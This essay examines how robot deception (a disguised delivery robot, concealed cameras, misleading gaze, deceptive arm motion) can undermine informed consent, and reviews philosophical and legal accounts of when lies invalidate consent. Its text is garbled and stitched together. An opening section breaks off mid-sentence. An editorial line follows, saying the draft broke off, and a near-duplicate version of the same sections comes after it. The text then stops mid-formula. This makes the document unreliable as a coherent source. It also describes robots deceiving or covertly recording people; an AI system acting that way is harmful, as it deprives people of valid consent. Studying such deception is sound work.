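# How robot deception can distort what a person believes and undermine informed consent

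## What informed consent requires and what counts as robot deception

Robot deception occurs when a robot's signal, appearance or behaviour gives a person a false impression. Informed consent is permission given freely by someone who is capable of deciding and has received and understood the relevant information. Deception can undermine this consent because people let robots watch, touch, help, teach and accompany them based on what they believe about those robots. If those beliefs are false, the permission may not cover what the robot does.

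In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a wheeled robot outside the locked entrances of two Harvard student dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, a food delivery company the researchers had invented, and said it was making a delivery. Of 21 people who came to the door alone, 16 let it in. When the robot had no branding and gave no reason, 3 of 16 did. Almost everyone who met the disguised robot said afterwards that they thought it was delivering cookies. In fact, a hidden operator was steering the robot and receiving live sound and video from it.

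The people who held the door agreed to admit a delivery because the researchers had led them to believe, falsely, that there was one. The gap between the two rates suggests that many of them would have refused had they known the truth, though the groups are small and the plain robot did not tell anyone the truth either. In 15 of the study's 72 trials, somebody raised the possibility of a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they still helped the robot through the door. Identifying a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have led the person to refuse had they known it, therefore takes some care.

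### The elements of informed consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that people consent to an act under a particular description. In its example, a man who consents to a physician touching his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. Likewise, the people at the dormitory door agreed to let in a delivery robot, which is different from agreeing to let in a stranger's camera, even when both descriptions fit the same machine.

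The reference entry *Informed Consent* on Encyclopedia.com reproduces a list by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress of seven elements that make an agreement informed consent: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommended plan, understanding, a decision, and authorisation of the plan. A robot seldom comes with a recommended plan, and deciding and authorising can count as one act of permission, which leaves five elements.

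Capacity is the ability to understand a matter and decide on it. When a person lacks capacity, someone else usually gives permission on their behalf, which is called proxy consent. A child's willing agreement, known as assent, carries some weight but is not enough on its own.

The disclosure requirement governs what the party asking for consent must tell the other person and what they must not misrepresent. The Stanford entry describes three legal standards for how much they must disclose, and these can require different things. Suppose a robot in a care home sends video to its manufacturer. Under the professional standard, the home must mention this if people in the field customarily do. Under the reasonable person standard, it must do so if a reasonable resident would find the fact pertinent. Under the individual standard, it must do so if this particular resident would find the fact pertinent,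 given her own and possibly unreasonable idea of a good life. The individual standard comes closest to a test for deal-breakers.

The understanding requirement concerns what a person must grasp for their consent to be valid, whoever supplied the information. Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Clinical trial participants often overestimate how much they will benefit, even after being told in plain language that they may receive a placebo or that the trial serves science more than their own health. But a patient who specializes in the relevant field may understand everything without being told. Scholars disagree about how much understanding valid consent requires. Bromwich and Millum (2013), for instance, treat disclosure and understanding as separate requirements and hold that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose.

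Consent must also be voluntary, because a well-informed person can still give way to pressure. In an experiment described in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), participants learned at the start that they could stop a series of menial tasks whenever they liked. Each time they tried to stop, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some explained that they continued because they thought the robot could not respond to anything unexpected, so arguing with it was pointless.

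Last comes the act of permission, which can be anything from a signature to not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

### Why medicine and research ask for more

Most agreements in daily life do not meet this standard, and nobody expects them to. Berzuk and her co-authors would be the wrong way to put it for a group whose

That draft broke off in a garbled sentence, so here is the complete section from the start.

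## What informed consent requires and what counts as robot deception

Robot deception occurs when a robot's signal, appearance or behaviour gives a person a false impression. Informed consent is permission from someone who is capable of deciding, has received the relevant information, understands it and chooses freely. Deception can undermine consent because people let robots watch, touch, help, teach and accompany them based on what they believe about those robots. If those beliefs are false, the permission may not cover what the robot does.

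In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a wheeled robot outside the locked entrances of two Harvard student dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, a fictitious food delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. Of 21 people who came to the door alone, 16 let it in. When the robot had no branding and gave no reason, 3 of 16 did. Almost everyone who met the disguised robot said afterwards that they thought it was delivering cookies, but a hidden operator was steering it and receiving live sound and video from it.

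The people who held the door agreed to admit a delivery because the researchers had led them to believe, falsely, that there was one. The gap between the two rates suggests that many of them would have answered differently had they known the truth, though the groups are small and the plain robot did not tell anyone the truth either. People did not always refuse when something worried them. In 15 of the study's 72 trials somebody raised the possibility of a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped the robot through the door anyway. It therefore takes some care to identify a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led the person to refuse had they known it.

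### The elements of informed consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that people consent to an act under a particular description. For example, a man who consents to a physician's touching his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. Likewise, the people at the dormitory door agreed to let in "a delivery robot", which is a different description from "a stranger's camera", even though both refer to the same machine.

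The reference entry *Informed Consent* on Encyclopedia.com reproduces a list of seven elements of informed consent by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommended plan, understanding, a decision, and authorisation of the plan. A robot seldom comes with a recommended plan, and deciding and authorising can count as one act of permission, which leaves five elements.

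Capacity is the ability to understand a decision and make it. When a person lacks capacity, the usual fallback is proxy consent, in which someone else gives permission on their behalf. A child's willing agreement, known as assent, carries some weight but is not enough on its own.

The disclosure requirement covers what the party asking for consent must tell the other person and what they must not misrepresent. The Stanford entry describes three legal standards for how much they must disclose, which can give different results. Suppose a robot in a care home sends video to its manufacturer. Under the professional standard, the home must mention this if people in the field customarily do. Under the reasonable person standard, it must do so if a reasonable resident would find the fact pertinent. The individual standard, which comes closest to a test for deal-breakers, requires disclosure if this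 particular resident would find the fact pertinent, given her own and possibly unreasonable idea of a good life.

The understanding requirement concerns what a person must understand for their consent to be valid, whoever supplied the information. Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Participants in clinical trials often hear in plain language that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial serves science more than their own health, and still overestimate how much they could benefit. Conversely, a patient who is a specialist in the relevant field may understand everything without any disclosure. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding valid consent requires. Bromwich and Millum (2013), for instance, hold that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose.

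Consent must also be voluntary, and even a well-informed person can give in to pressure. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew from the start that they could stop a series of menial tasks at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they continued because they thought the robot could not respond to anything new, so there was little point in arguing with it.

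Last comes the act of permission, which can be anything from a signature to not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

### Why medicine and research ask for more

Most everyday agreements fall well short of this standard. Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, explain from a mainly Canadian perspective that contract law typically works on a "buyer beware" basis. The parties to a contract must share an understanding of its essentials, but much of the burden of finding things out falls on the buyer.

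Medicine and research shift that burden to the expert for several reasons. The patient usually cannot work out the risks without help, and even a truthful description can mislead. Someone who agrees to a "tissue removal", for example, may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. The intervention also affects the patient's body, often with serious consequences. Finally, both fields have a history of abuse. The Nuremberg Code responded to the Nazi experiments by making the subject's voluntary consent essential.

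Philosophers also offer deeper justifications for consent rules, and which one we accept affects how we should judge a misleading robot. If the rules exist to protect autonomy, a person's control over their own life, then a serious misunderstanding is a problem whatever its cause. If they exist to prevent abuses such as fraud and coercion, it matters much more whether the other party misled the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes difficulties with each justification taken alone. If a doctor explains a risk clearly but then notices that the patient has misunderstood, the doctor seems obliged to try again, even though nobody has committed fraud.

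Berzuk and colleagues argue that "buyer beware" is not good enough for social robots, which use human or animal cues to interact with people. One of their better arguments comes from the law of mistaken identity. A contract made in writing can be void if one party lied about who they were, but when people deal face to face, courts strongly presume that each can see whom they are dealing with. Robots undermine this presumption because their appearance may be what gives people the wrong idea of their abilities.

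That is a good reason to want more than "buyer beware", but not to treat every robot like surgery. The medical requirement itself applies only to substantial intrusions. The medical standard is much more appropriate for a robot that lifts a patient or records in a bedroom than for one that hands over a coffee.

### Defining robot deception

The most useful starting definition comes from the philosopher John Danaher. In *Robot Betrayal*, he holds that a robot deceives when it (a) uses a signal, whether speech or a humanlike cue, in a way that (b) violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal and (c) serves an ulterior end, either the robot's or a third party's.

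Part (b) refers to expectations because whether a statement is true doesn't settle whether it is deceptive. A speaker can mislead with an irrelevant truth. A friend who responds to your bad poem by mentioning the work you put into it dodges the question, but ordinary politeness allows this. Danaher takes this idea from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell's account of deceptive speech and extends it to how robots look and move.

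Part (c) requires a goal, where many standard definitions require the deceiver to have an intention. Those definitions fit robots badly, because whether a robot has intentions is one of the things people may be deceived about. A goal is easier to identify, because even a simple algorithm works towards an output, and in many cases the goal will trace back to whoever designed or sells the machine. Robot Grub meets all three conditions. The branding and the spoken line were the signals, people expect a delivery company's robot to be making deliveries, and the researchers' goal was to see who would open the door.

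Writers disagree about whether deception needs a purpose, and Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, say that it does not. They argue that someone who believes a robot cares about them is being deceived, whatever the manufacturer intended. They give the example of camouflaged moths, which fool predators through evolution and not by design. They also point to baby dolls in dementia care, which were originally children's toys. Some people with dementia take the dolls for real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them.

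Tom Sorell and Heather Draper think the Sharkeys' definition counts too much as deception, and they require "the intentional creation of false beliefs". The philosopher Thomas Carson also includes intention in his rough definition of deception. For Sissela Bok, a lie requires an intention to deceive, but a person who passes on a falsehood in good faith may deceive without lying.

The doll example supports the Sharkeys' argument better than the moth example does. Camouflage exists because it kept moths alive, so a defender of part (c) could accept that function as a kind of end. The doll has no such function, which makes it the harder case for part (c). Calling the doll a deception implies that any object somebody badly misreads has deceived them. But refusing to call it one is also a problem, because the person's belief is just as false as it would be if a swindler had planted it.

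This dispute matters less for consent than one might expect. Medical ethics already covers misunderstandings that someone foresees but does not intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who explains a treatment in obscure Latin merely to impress, foreseeing that the patient will not follow, is broadly thought to violate informed consent, even without meaning to mislead. Robot makers can be in a similar position. Sharkey and Sharkey cite Andreas Matthias's view that a machine's "I love you" involves a deception that its makers may foresee without intending. Intention still matters for blame, but much less for whether the person understood what they were agreeing to.

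### Sorting deceptions by target, beneficiary, means and content

Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin (2013), roboticists at Georgia Tech, drew up an early classification of robot deception in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human-robot interaction). It uses three two-way distinctions, which give eight combinations.

The first is whether the robot deceives a human or something else, such as an animal or another robot. Informed consent is at issue only when the target is human, because only humans can give it.

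The second is who benefits from the deception. It can serve the deceiver or the deceived, and Shim's *Robot Deception* gives the white lie "you look great today!" as an example of the latter. Berzuk and colleagues object to the idea of a robot deceiving for its own benefit, because self-interest requires a self, which robots do not have. It is therefore usually more sensible to ask which company or person gains. Knowing who benefits reveals a motive but very little about how wrong the person's information is, since a lie told for someone's benefit can leave them as badly informed as a selfish one.

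The third distinction, between passive physical traits (such as painted eyes) and active behaviour (such as a turn of the head), identifies the source of the false information. Painted eyes mislead for as long as they are in view, while a movement or a sentence misleads at a particular moment, which may come before or after the person agrees. Robot Grub used both a passive trait, its branded box, and an active behaviour, its spoken line.

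For consent, the most important thing to know about a deception is what the false belief is about. None of the three distinctions identifies this, but Danaher sorts deceptions by it.

In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. For example, a diagnostic robot might give a patient a false picture of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. The patient may understand the robot perfectly well and still consent because of a false belief about their health.

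In superficial state deception, a robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it appears to look at someone but cannot see. This can lead the person to overestimate the robot. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. The standard example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. The person then underestimates what the robot can do, and therefore what they are exposing themselves to.

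Danaher regards hidden state deception as a form of betrayal and the most serious of the three kinds. He argues that most superficial state deception is not deception at all, because outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of inner states. Berzuk and colleagues think this ranking underrates the other kinds. Someone who overestimates a robot may trust it too much and make bad decisions. The kinds can also reinforce one another. For example, a false statement about the world may be more convincing from a robot because the listener assumes that it looked the fact up online rather than relying on a fallible memory.

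The scheme also has a gap, because people can be too poorly informed to consent without having been deceived. Danaher's definition of hidden state deception requires a signal that conceals something. If a robot has an undisguised microphone that nobody mentions, it is not obvious that anyone has been deceived, yet the owner may well have failed to meet the disclosure requirement.

### Design congruence and perceptual congruence

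In September 2025 Berzuk and colleagues connected both classifications to informed consent. In their view, Shim and Arkin's distinctions show the different ways a robot can corrupt the information a person holds, while Danaher's ranking, like consent law, addresses whether people can decide well on the information they have. They also introduce design congruence, the match between how a robot presents itself and what it can do, and perceptual congruence, the match between what a user believes about an interaction and what is technically happening.

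One argument is that incongruent design, which presents a robot as doing something it is not, leads to a failure of understanding. Consider a robot that keeps its eyes on the user's face. Its software is only tracking a face, but the gaze presents the robot as paying attention. The user then anthropomorphizes the robot, attributing human characteristics to it, as people do with faces and lifelike movement. The user might assume that it follows the conversation, cares how the conversation turns out, or stops watching when it looks away. These would be reasonable guesses about a person, but they may all be wrong about the robot. If the user agrees to something because of them, the understanding requirement for informed consent may not be met.

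Infants follow a robot's gaze much as they follow a person's, and adults see agency and emotion in moving abstract shapes. Berzuk and colleagues infer that the false impression that a robot has agency or emotion can persist even after a clear explanation, just as people grow attached to film characters they know are invented. That is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often an explanation fails.

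A robot that creates an illusion does not always cause a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey compare some robot demonstrations to a magic show, in which a knowledgeable audience enjoys the illusion without believing it. False beliefs can also come from other sources, such as advertising. The Sharkeys mention the marketing of a toy robot called Cozmo as having "real emotions".

Berzuk and colleagues also make the stronger claim that every social robot involves some incongruence of both kinds. Taken at face value, this would mean that nobody could ever give fully informed consent to one. They step back from that conclusion and advise designers to be open about the illusion and, where possible, confine it to matters with little relevance to the user's decision. This seems right, and it makes the main question whether a false impression affects that decision. The false impression given by a robot's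 smile may make no difference to whether someone wants the robot in the room, while one about its camera is much more likely to make them refuse it.

Their own test case, which is harder, involves NAO, a small humanoid robot that researchers used in a session of roughly 15 minutes with an autistic child. The parents of such a child can read an explanation of what the robot does, which may bring their beliefs close enough to the facts for their proxy consent to count. The child may find the same explanation much harder to grasp, and may go on confiding in a robot that could be recording every word.

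## When a lie or a false belief invalidates consent

A person can be wrong about many things and still give valid consent. Someone who lets a nurse draw blood may be wrong about the nurse's age, politics and home town, and few people would call the blood draw a violation. Almost everyone would call it one if the "nurse" were a visitor who had put on a uniform. It is hard to say exactly what separates the two cases. Much of the recent philosophical debate about this concerns sex, where people often lie and where acting without consent is a grave wrong.

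Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, rejects what he calls the Lenient Thesis, the common view that tricking someone into sex by lying about things like one's hair colour, job or romantic intentions is only a minor wrong. He argues that the wrong is serious whenever the lie conceals a deal-breaker, however trivial the fact may seem to anyone else.

### Waiving only the rights we intend to waive

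Dougherty's explanation of why such a lie invalidates consent has five steps.

1. Each of us has rights over our own body and property. By default, other people may not touch the one or use the other.
2. Consent waives some of these rights. A customer at the hairdresser's permits the hairdresser to touch her hair, but not the rest of her body.
3. The rights we waive are the rights we intend to waive. Dougherty calls this the Intentions Thesis. These rights give each person control over a small part of the world, and that control would be incomplete if we could lose a right by consenting to something we never meant to allow. He adds that promises work in the same way, since people promise only what they take themselves to be promising.
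4. Our intentions have limits that we may never put into words. Someone who plans to buy a puppy does not intend to buy one with rabies, even if rabies has never crossed their mind.
5. A deal-breaker falls outside those limits. If what happens has a feature that would have made the person refuse, they have not waived their right against it, and so they have not consented to it.

Nothing in these steps is specific to sex, and Dougherty supports them with everyday examples. In one, his friend Aisha wants to leave her dog in his flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane, and he comes home to a Chihuahua. Aisha can hardly defend herself by saying that he agreed to let in her dog, because he agreed to let in a Great Dane.

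Dougherty thinks consent to sex seems different from other kinds of consent only because people still moralize about which reasons for refusing sex are respectable. If each person may decide what matters to them in a partner, nobody else can rule that a lie about military service or loving animals is too minor to invalidate consent.

Under this argument, some lies leave consent valid. Suppose someone pretends to admire a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, and the two later sleep together. If the stranger would have made the same decision knowing the admiration was fake, the lie did not conceal a deal-breaker and the consent is valid.

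### Stalin's skis and the duty to check

The fifth step does not depend on lying, so a false belief alone is enough to prevent consent. In Dougherty's example, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. On Dougherty's account, Courtney has not consented, because she would have refused if she had known.

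He accepts this result. Candace seems innocent, he says, because she could not reasonably have known, which fully excuses her. To show that the excuse explains our reaction, he changes the story so that Candace does know about Stalin and about Courtney's objection. In this version, it seems clear that she lacks Courtney's consent. Whether Courtney consents depends on what she thinks or says, which is the same in both versions, so if she does not consent in one, she does not consent in the other.

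Bromwich and Millum (2018) reject this in *Lies, Control, and Consent* and argue that Dougherty's account has other implausible results, including one about the duty to check whether consent is valid. In general, people who have good reason to suspect that consent is invalid should check. For example, a doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury must find out whether he can make decisions, even if that means a delay and a psychiatric evaluation. But two near-strangers at the end of a successful first date can each be fairly confident that some fact about them would put the other off, such as how they once voted, what they watch on television or an insult from their school days. If any such fact invalidates consent, they ought to spend an hour or so going through the possibilities before they have sex.

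Regret is another problem for Dougherty's test. Suppose Riya disapproves of adultery, knows that Owen is married, sleeps with him anyway and feels terrible. Had she known how bad she would feel, she would have refused. She made a poor decision, but Owen did not violate her rights. Yet the test depends on whether she would still have been happy to go ahead if she had known every feature of the event, and she would not have been, so her consent fails. Suppose instead that Owen had lied about being married and Riya later found that she did not mind. Under the test, her change of heart would also seem to make her consent valid after the fact.

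Dougherty could try to exclude feelings that come later. Bromwich and Millum argue that a cut-off at the moment of agreement would be arbitrary, because consent is always about something that has yet to happen.

The idea of a deal-breaker also has a problem, which Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) illustrate in *Not What I Agreed To*. Janet would never sleep with a registered Republican. Ted is registered as one, but only so that he can vote for the most liberal candidate in the Republican primary, and he votes for the Democrat in the general election. Janet would refuse if she knew only about his registration, but she would agree if she knew the whole story. Whether "the truth" would have changed her answer therefore depends on how much of it we imagine her hearing.

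### Weak deal-breakers and harmless lies

Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, objects that deal-breakers vary in strength. He argues that deception makes a decision less voluntary by degrees, as pressure does, and invalidates consent only beyond some threshold. For example, a woman who prefers not to sleep with older men may like a man with dyed hair so much that she would have accepted him knowing his age if circumstances had been only slightly different. A devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion would not have knowingly accepted such a man in any remotely similar circumstances. On Manson's view, a lie about religion could invalidate the devout woman's consent while the hair dye leaves the first woman's intact.

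Bromwich and Millum answer that the lie works equally well in both cases. It would be little comfort to hear that you would not have minded if your life had gone slightly differently. They accept that threats come in degrees, because we can ask how much pressure a person could reasonably resist, but they see no equivalent for a lie that someone believes. This is a good reply, but it does not address Manson's other main example.

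In that example, a woman often sees an unkempt man called Bob wandering the streets at night. She assumes he is homeless and leaves out a parcel of winter clothes with his name on it. Bob is in fact a well-paid professor of logic. He is puzzled, but the parcel is clearly for him, so he takes it. Manson thinks he does so with her consent. If she had put up a sign offering clothes to the homeless, Bob would have had no permission to take any. With the parcel, she permits a particular person to take the clothes because of what she assumes about him, whereas with the sign she would permit only people of a certain type to take them. On Dougherty's account, Bob lacks her consent in both cases.

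Manson seems right about Bob, but Bob did not cause the mistake. If he had dressed up as a homeless man to get the parcel, it would still have had his name on it, but it would be much harder to say he had done nothing wrong. So the source of a false belief may matter as well as its content.

Jubb (2017) argues in *Consent and Deception* that people may sometimes lie even about a deal-breaker. He imagines a landlord who insists that tenants sing in the shower every morning. In his view, a tenant who falsely promises to sing does not wrong the landlord, but one who lies about being able to pay the rent does. The cases differ because people have an interest in a private space where they can do as they like, which gives the tenant some protection against the demand to sing. Jubb also defends people who hide their loss of faith from relatives who would otherwise stop inviting them to family occasions,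 because many valuable relationships would be harder to sustain without some concealment.

These examples are persuasive about how wrong a lie is, but less so about consent. It is odd to say that the landlord agreed to a tenant who does not sing. Jubb's argument lets us say instead that the landlord has not fully consented, but that the tenant does not need full consent. If so, deception can invalidate consent in the strict sense without always making it seriously wrong to go ahead.

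### Deception as control over a decision

Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that a lie about a deal-breaker invalidates consent, even when the subject is trivial. But they think he gives the wrong reason because he confuses the disclosure requirement with the understanding requirement. Dougherty attributes the problem to what the person failed to understand, while Bromwich and Millum attribute it to what the other party did with information that the person lacked.

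They explain this by comparing deception with threats. Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could get it by threatening to post intimate pictures of him online. Or, knowing that he worries about refugees, she could tell him that she is collecting for refugee children and then keep the money. Both methods let her control a decision that he has a right to make himself, so he doesn't hand over the money voluntarily in either case.

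On this account, deception invalidates consent when it conceals a fact that is a deal-breaker for the person consenting, and the party asking for consent has reason to think so. The deception need not involve a lie. A doctor who lists a drug's side effects but omits a serious one has said nothing false, but the patient will naturally assume the list includes every serious risk.

The account fits the earlier cases well. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did and could not control Courtney's decision, so Courtney's consent is valid. Owen and Riya do not have to question each other for an hour. Later regret or approval makes no difference, because control depends on what happened up to the decision.

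Its drawback is that the validity of one person's consent depends partly on what somebody else knew. Courtney's beliefs and wishes are the same whether or not Candace knows about Stalin, but Courtney's consent is valid only if Candace doesn't know. That is awkward if consent rules exist to protect Courtney's autonomy, but less so if they exist to prevent abuse. The account also gives people a motive to avoid learning inconvenient facts, as Bromwich and Millum acknowledge.

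### Valid consent to something else

Tilton and Ichikawa suggest that in many of these cases the consent is valid but covers a different act from the one that took place. In their main example, Evelyn agrees to have sex with Bryson using a condom. He has lied about being willing to use one, and removes it without her noticing. They argue that Evelyn gave valid consent to sex with a condom and no consent to sex without one.

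They support this by varying the story. If Bryson had lied but then changed his mind and kept the condom on, he would have done exactly what Evelyn had agreed to, which suggests that her agreement was valid. If he had been sincere when she agreed and removed the condom later, he would have violated her consent just as badly without having lied to her. So the lie may have given Bryson his opportunity, but it is not what makes his act nonconsensual.

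What a "yes" covers depends on any conditions the person states. Tilton and Ichikawa think that social convention supplies the rest. A woman who tells her date that he may kiss her at her front door has permitted a kiss on the lips, even though nobody mentioned lips, but she has not permitted him to kiss her wherever he likes. Likewise, people do not normally make sex conditional on whether a partner's polite compliments were sincere. Someone who wants to make that a condition has to say so.

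This approach leaves unusual wishes unprotected until someone voices them. Conventions can also be unclear or unjust. Tilton and Ichikawa recognise, for example, that conventions in some communities could oblige trans people to disclose that they are trans, at some risk to their safety.

Their proposal does not entirely replace the idea of control. Suppose a surgeon falsely tells a patient that they need an invasive operation, then performs it. The patient agreed to the act that took place, but Tilton and Ichikawa accept that the lie plausibly invalidates the consent, and Bromwich and Millum can explain why.

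### Fraud about the act and fraud about a side issue

Lawyers have long made a similar distinction. Fraud in the factum is deception about the nature of the act, as when someone is tricked into signing a contract they believe is a Christmas card. Fraud in the inducement is deception about another matter that gives the person a reason to agree, as when someone knowingly signs away a house because of a lie that the bank is about to take it.

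In sexual offence cases, courts have traditionally held that only fraud in the factum, or deception about the nature of the act itself, invalidates consent. In practice, this has mostly meant disguising sex as a medical procedure or impersonating a woman's husband. Dougherty objects that the other person is part of a sexual act, so facts about that person are not incidental to it.

In other areas, judges often say that fraud invalidates consent of any kind, but Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, shows that American courts do not always follow this rule. She contrasts two New York cases. In 1888 a court held that a man had committed abduction by luring a young woman onto a ship to Panama with the promise of a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. Two years later a man boarded a ship to Mexico because he was promised railway work at 35 US dollars a month,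 but the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime".

The legal distinction fits these cases fairly well, since the woman was wrong about the kind of work and the man only about the pay. But the result depends on how we describe what each person agreed to. If the man agreed to "railway work in Mexico", the lie was about a side issue, but if he agreed to "a job at 35 dollars a month", he never got what he agreed to. Tilton and Ichikawa's appeal to stated conditions and conventions is one way to choose between such descriptions without picking the one that gives the answer we want.

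### What most people think

Philosophers tend to assume that clear, intentional fraud about a deal-breaker invalidates consent. Sommers tested whether the public agrees. She recruited American adults online and gave them short stories in which one person knowingly lied about another's deal-breaker. The participants rated how much the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

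| Subject of the lie | Respondents | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner is married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether insurance covers elective ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What the police are searching a flat for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Termites in a house for sale | 48 | 73 |
| A sexual partner's HIV status, where he transmits the virus | 52 | 49 |

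In the marriage story, 32% of respondents gave the maximum rating and only 12% gave one below the midpoint. In the surgery story, 66% were above the midpoint. People did not think well of the liars, rating the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and the man himself 13 for likeability. Sommers repeated the first five stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people. Most again judged that there was consent, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the five stories.

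Respondents may have meant only that the person had said yes. To test this, Sommers gave 111 people one of two stories about a man who wants to sleep with a woman called Ann. In one, he lies about being married, and in the other, he threatens to reveal her embarrassing secret. Ann goes along with him in both stories, and a separate group had rated the two tactics as about equally wrong. But the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, so respondents were judging more than whether she had gone along with him.

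People have a strong tendency to see consent despite deception, but there are exceptions, and another experiment gave mixed results. Its 101 participants read about Sophia, who would accept an operation on her bunion only if her insurance paid for it. In one version, the surgeon tells her that it won't, she refuses, and he operates anyway while she is unconscious for a different procedure. In the other, he falsely tells her that it will, and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, which is still below the midpoint of the scale. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment if he had lied first, which suggests that they gave Sophia's mistaken agreement some moral weight. But 60% of those who read about the lie said that, as jurors, they would find that he had committed battery by touching her without authorisation, which was not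 significantly different from the 69% who said so when she had refused.

People also don't treat all lies alike. Sommers gave 152 respondents one of three stories about sex. The average consent rating was 79 when a man lied about being married, 46 when he lied about his HIV status, and 26 when he pretended to be his twin, the woman's boyfriend. After a further study, Sommers concluded that people see a lie as invalidating consent when it concerns the essence of the activity. This is close to fraud in the factum.

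The essence explanation could easily become circular. If we call a fact essential only because lies about it seem to invalidate consent, we haven't explained why they do. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), which examines this explanation, argues that a fair test needs a measure of essence that does not itself rely on ideas about consent. For instance, researchers could ask some people which changes would turn an activity into a different one, and see whether their answers predict other people's judgements of consent.

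Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021) offer a complementary explanation in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*. They found that lay judgements of valid consent depend on whether a person has the capacity to make autonomous decisions, but not on whether the person exercises it. A sober adult who believes a lie still has this capacity.

Surveys cannot settle what consent requires. Even Tilton and Ichikawa, who are more permissive than Dougherty, would disagree with most respondents about the marriage story, because the woman in it makes clear that she will not sleep with married men. The results still matter in practice because, as Sommers points out, people who think they consented despite a lie may not complain or assert their rights.

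### When a robot carries the message

In most of these examples, one person asks for permission, tells the lie and gets what they want. With a robot, several parties may share those roles. A person may give permission to the manufacturer, a carer or a remote operator, and the false belief may come from the robot's design, a nurse's introduction or an advertisement.

Suppose a manufacturer hides that its companion robot sends recordings to the company. A carer honestly tells a resident that the robot records nothing, and the resident, who would otherwise have refused, lets it into her room. On Dougherty's account, she has not consented to the robot's presence, though the carer has a full excuse. On Bromwich and Millum's account, the carer resembles Candace with the skis, so the resident's consent may be valid as far as he is concerned, but the manufacturer cannot rely on it because it knew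 the truth. Tilton and Ichikawa would presumably say that she agreed to a robot that does not record, and this one does. The accounts disagree about the carer, but on all three the manufacturer cannot rely on her consent.

A false belief can also arise without anyone lying. A user may see a robot turn its head away and assume that it has stopped watching. If continued watching is a deal-breaker for the user, Dougherty's account implies that the user has not consented to it, even if the designers did not foresee this mistake. On Bromwich and Millum's account, the consent may well be valid at first. But once user tests or complaints give the manufacturer reason to expect the mistake, its silence starts to look like that of the doctor who leaves out a side effect. A manufacturer should not be able to avoid responsibility by choosing not to run the tests.

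Some of the objections to Dougherty are also weaker here. Two people on a date cannot tell each other everything that might put the other off, but a company that sells thousands of identical robots can find out which facts commonly make people refuse and disclose them to everyone. Jubb's defence of social lies is harder to apply, because it depends on interests such as privacy, esteem and intimacy, and a company's interest in getting its product into someone's home is not of this kind. A remote operator may have a good reason to withhold their name, but that does not justify hiding that a person is in control.

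Tilton and Ichikawa's approach relies on conventions that may not yet exist for robots. People broadly agree on what a dinner guest may do in their home, but it is much less clear whether letting in a robot includes letting it map the rooms, store what it hears or pass control to a stranger. Whoever asks for permission needs to spell out more when the conventions are less settled.

Whichever account is right, a judgement about whether deception has invalidated someone's consent needs answers to four questions:

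1. **What did the person agree to?** The description should include any conditions they stated and whatever they could reasonably take for granted. The broadest description that fits the facts, such as "a robot in the room", may hide the problem.
2. **What did they falsely believe?** The mistake might be about the world, about an ability that the robot lacks or about one that it conceals.
3. **Who caused the belief?** It also matters whether the party relying on the permission knew about the mistake or had reason to expect it.
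4. **Would the truth have changed the answer?** This means all of the relevant truth, as Janet's case shows, and the answer that the person would have given at the time, whatever they came to feel later.

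## A robot arm whose movement misleads about its goal

People watching a robot arm reach across a table usually guess what it is reaching for before it gets there. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, studied how a robot can move to make that guess wrong. They define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing the robot is not moving towards its actual goal. Their robot used no speech or facial expression, so any false belief came from the movement alone.

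### How an observer reads a path

The model assumes that an observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If the arm swings left, the left bottle becomes a likelier target because swinging left would be a wasteful way to reach the right one. For each possible goal, the observer compares the route the robot seems to be taking with the cheapest route it could have taken. Slightly rearranged, the formula is:

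P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)])

- G is a possible goal, such as the left bottle, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought it was before the robot moved.
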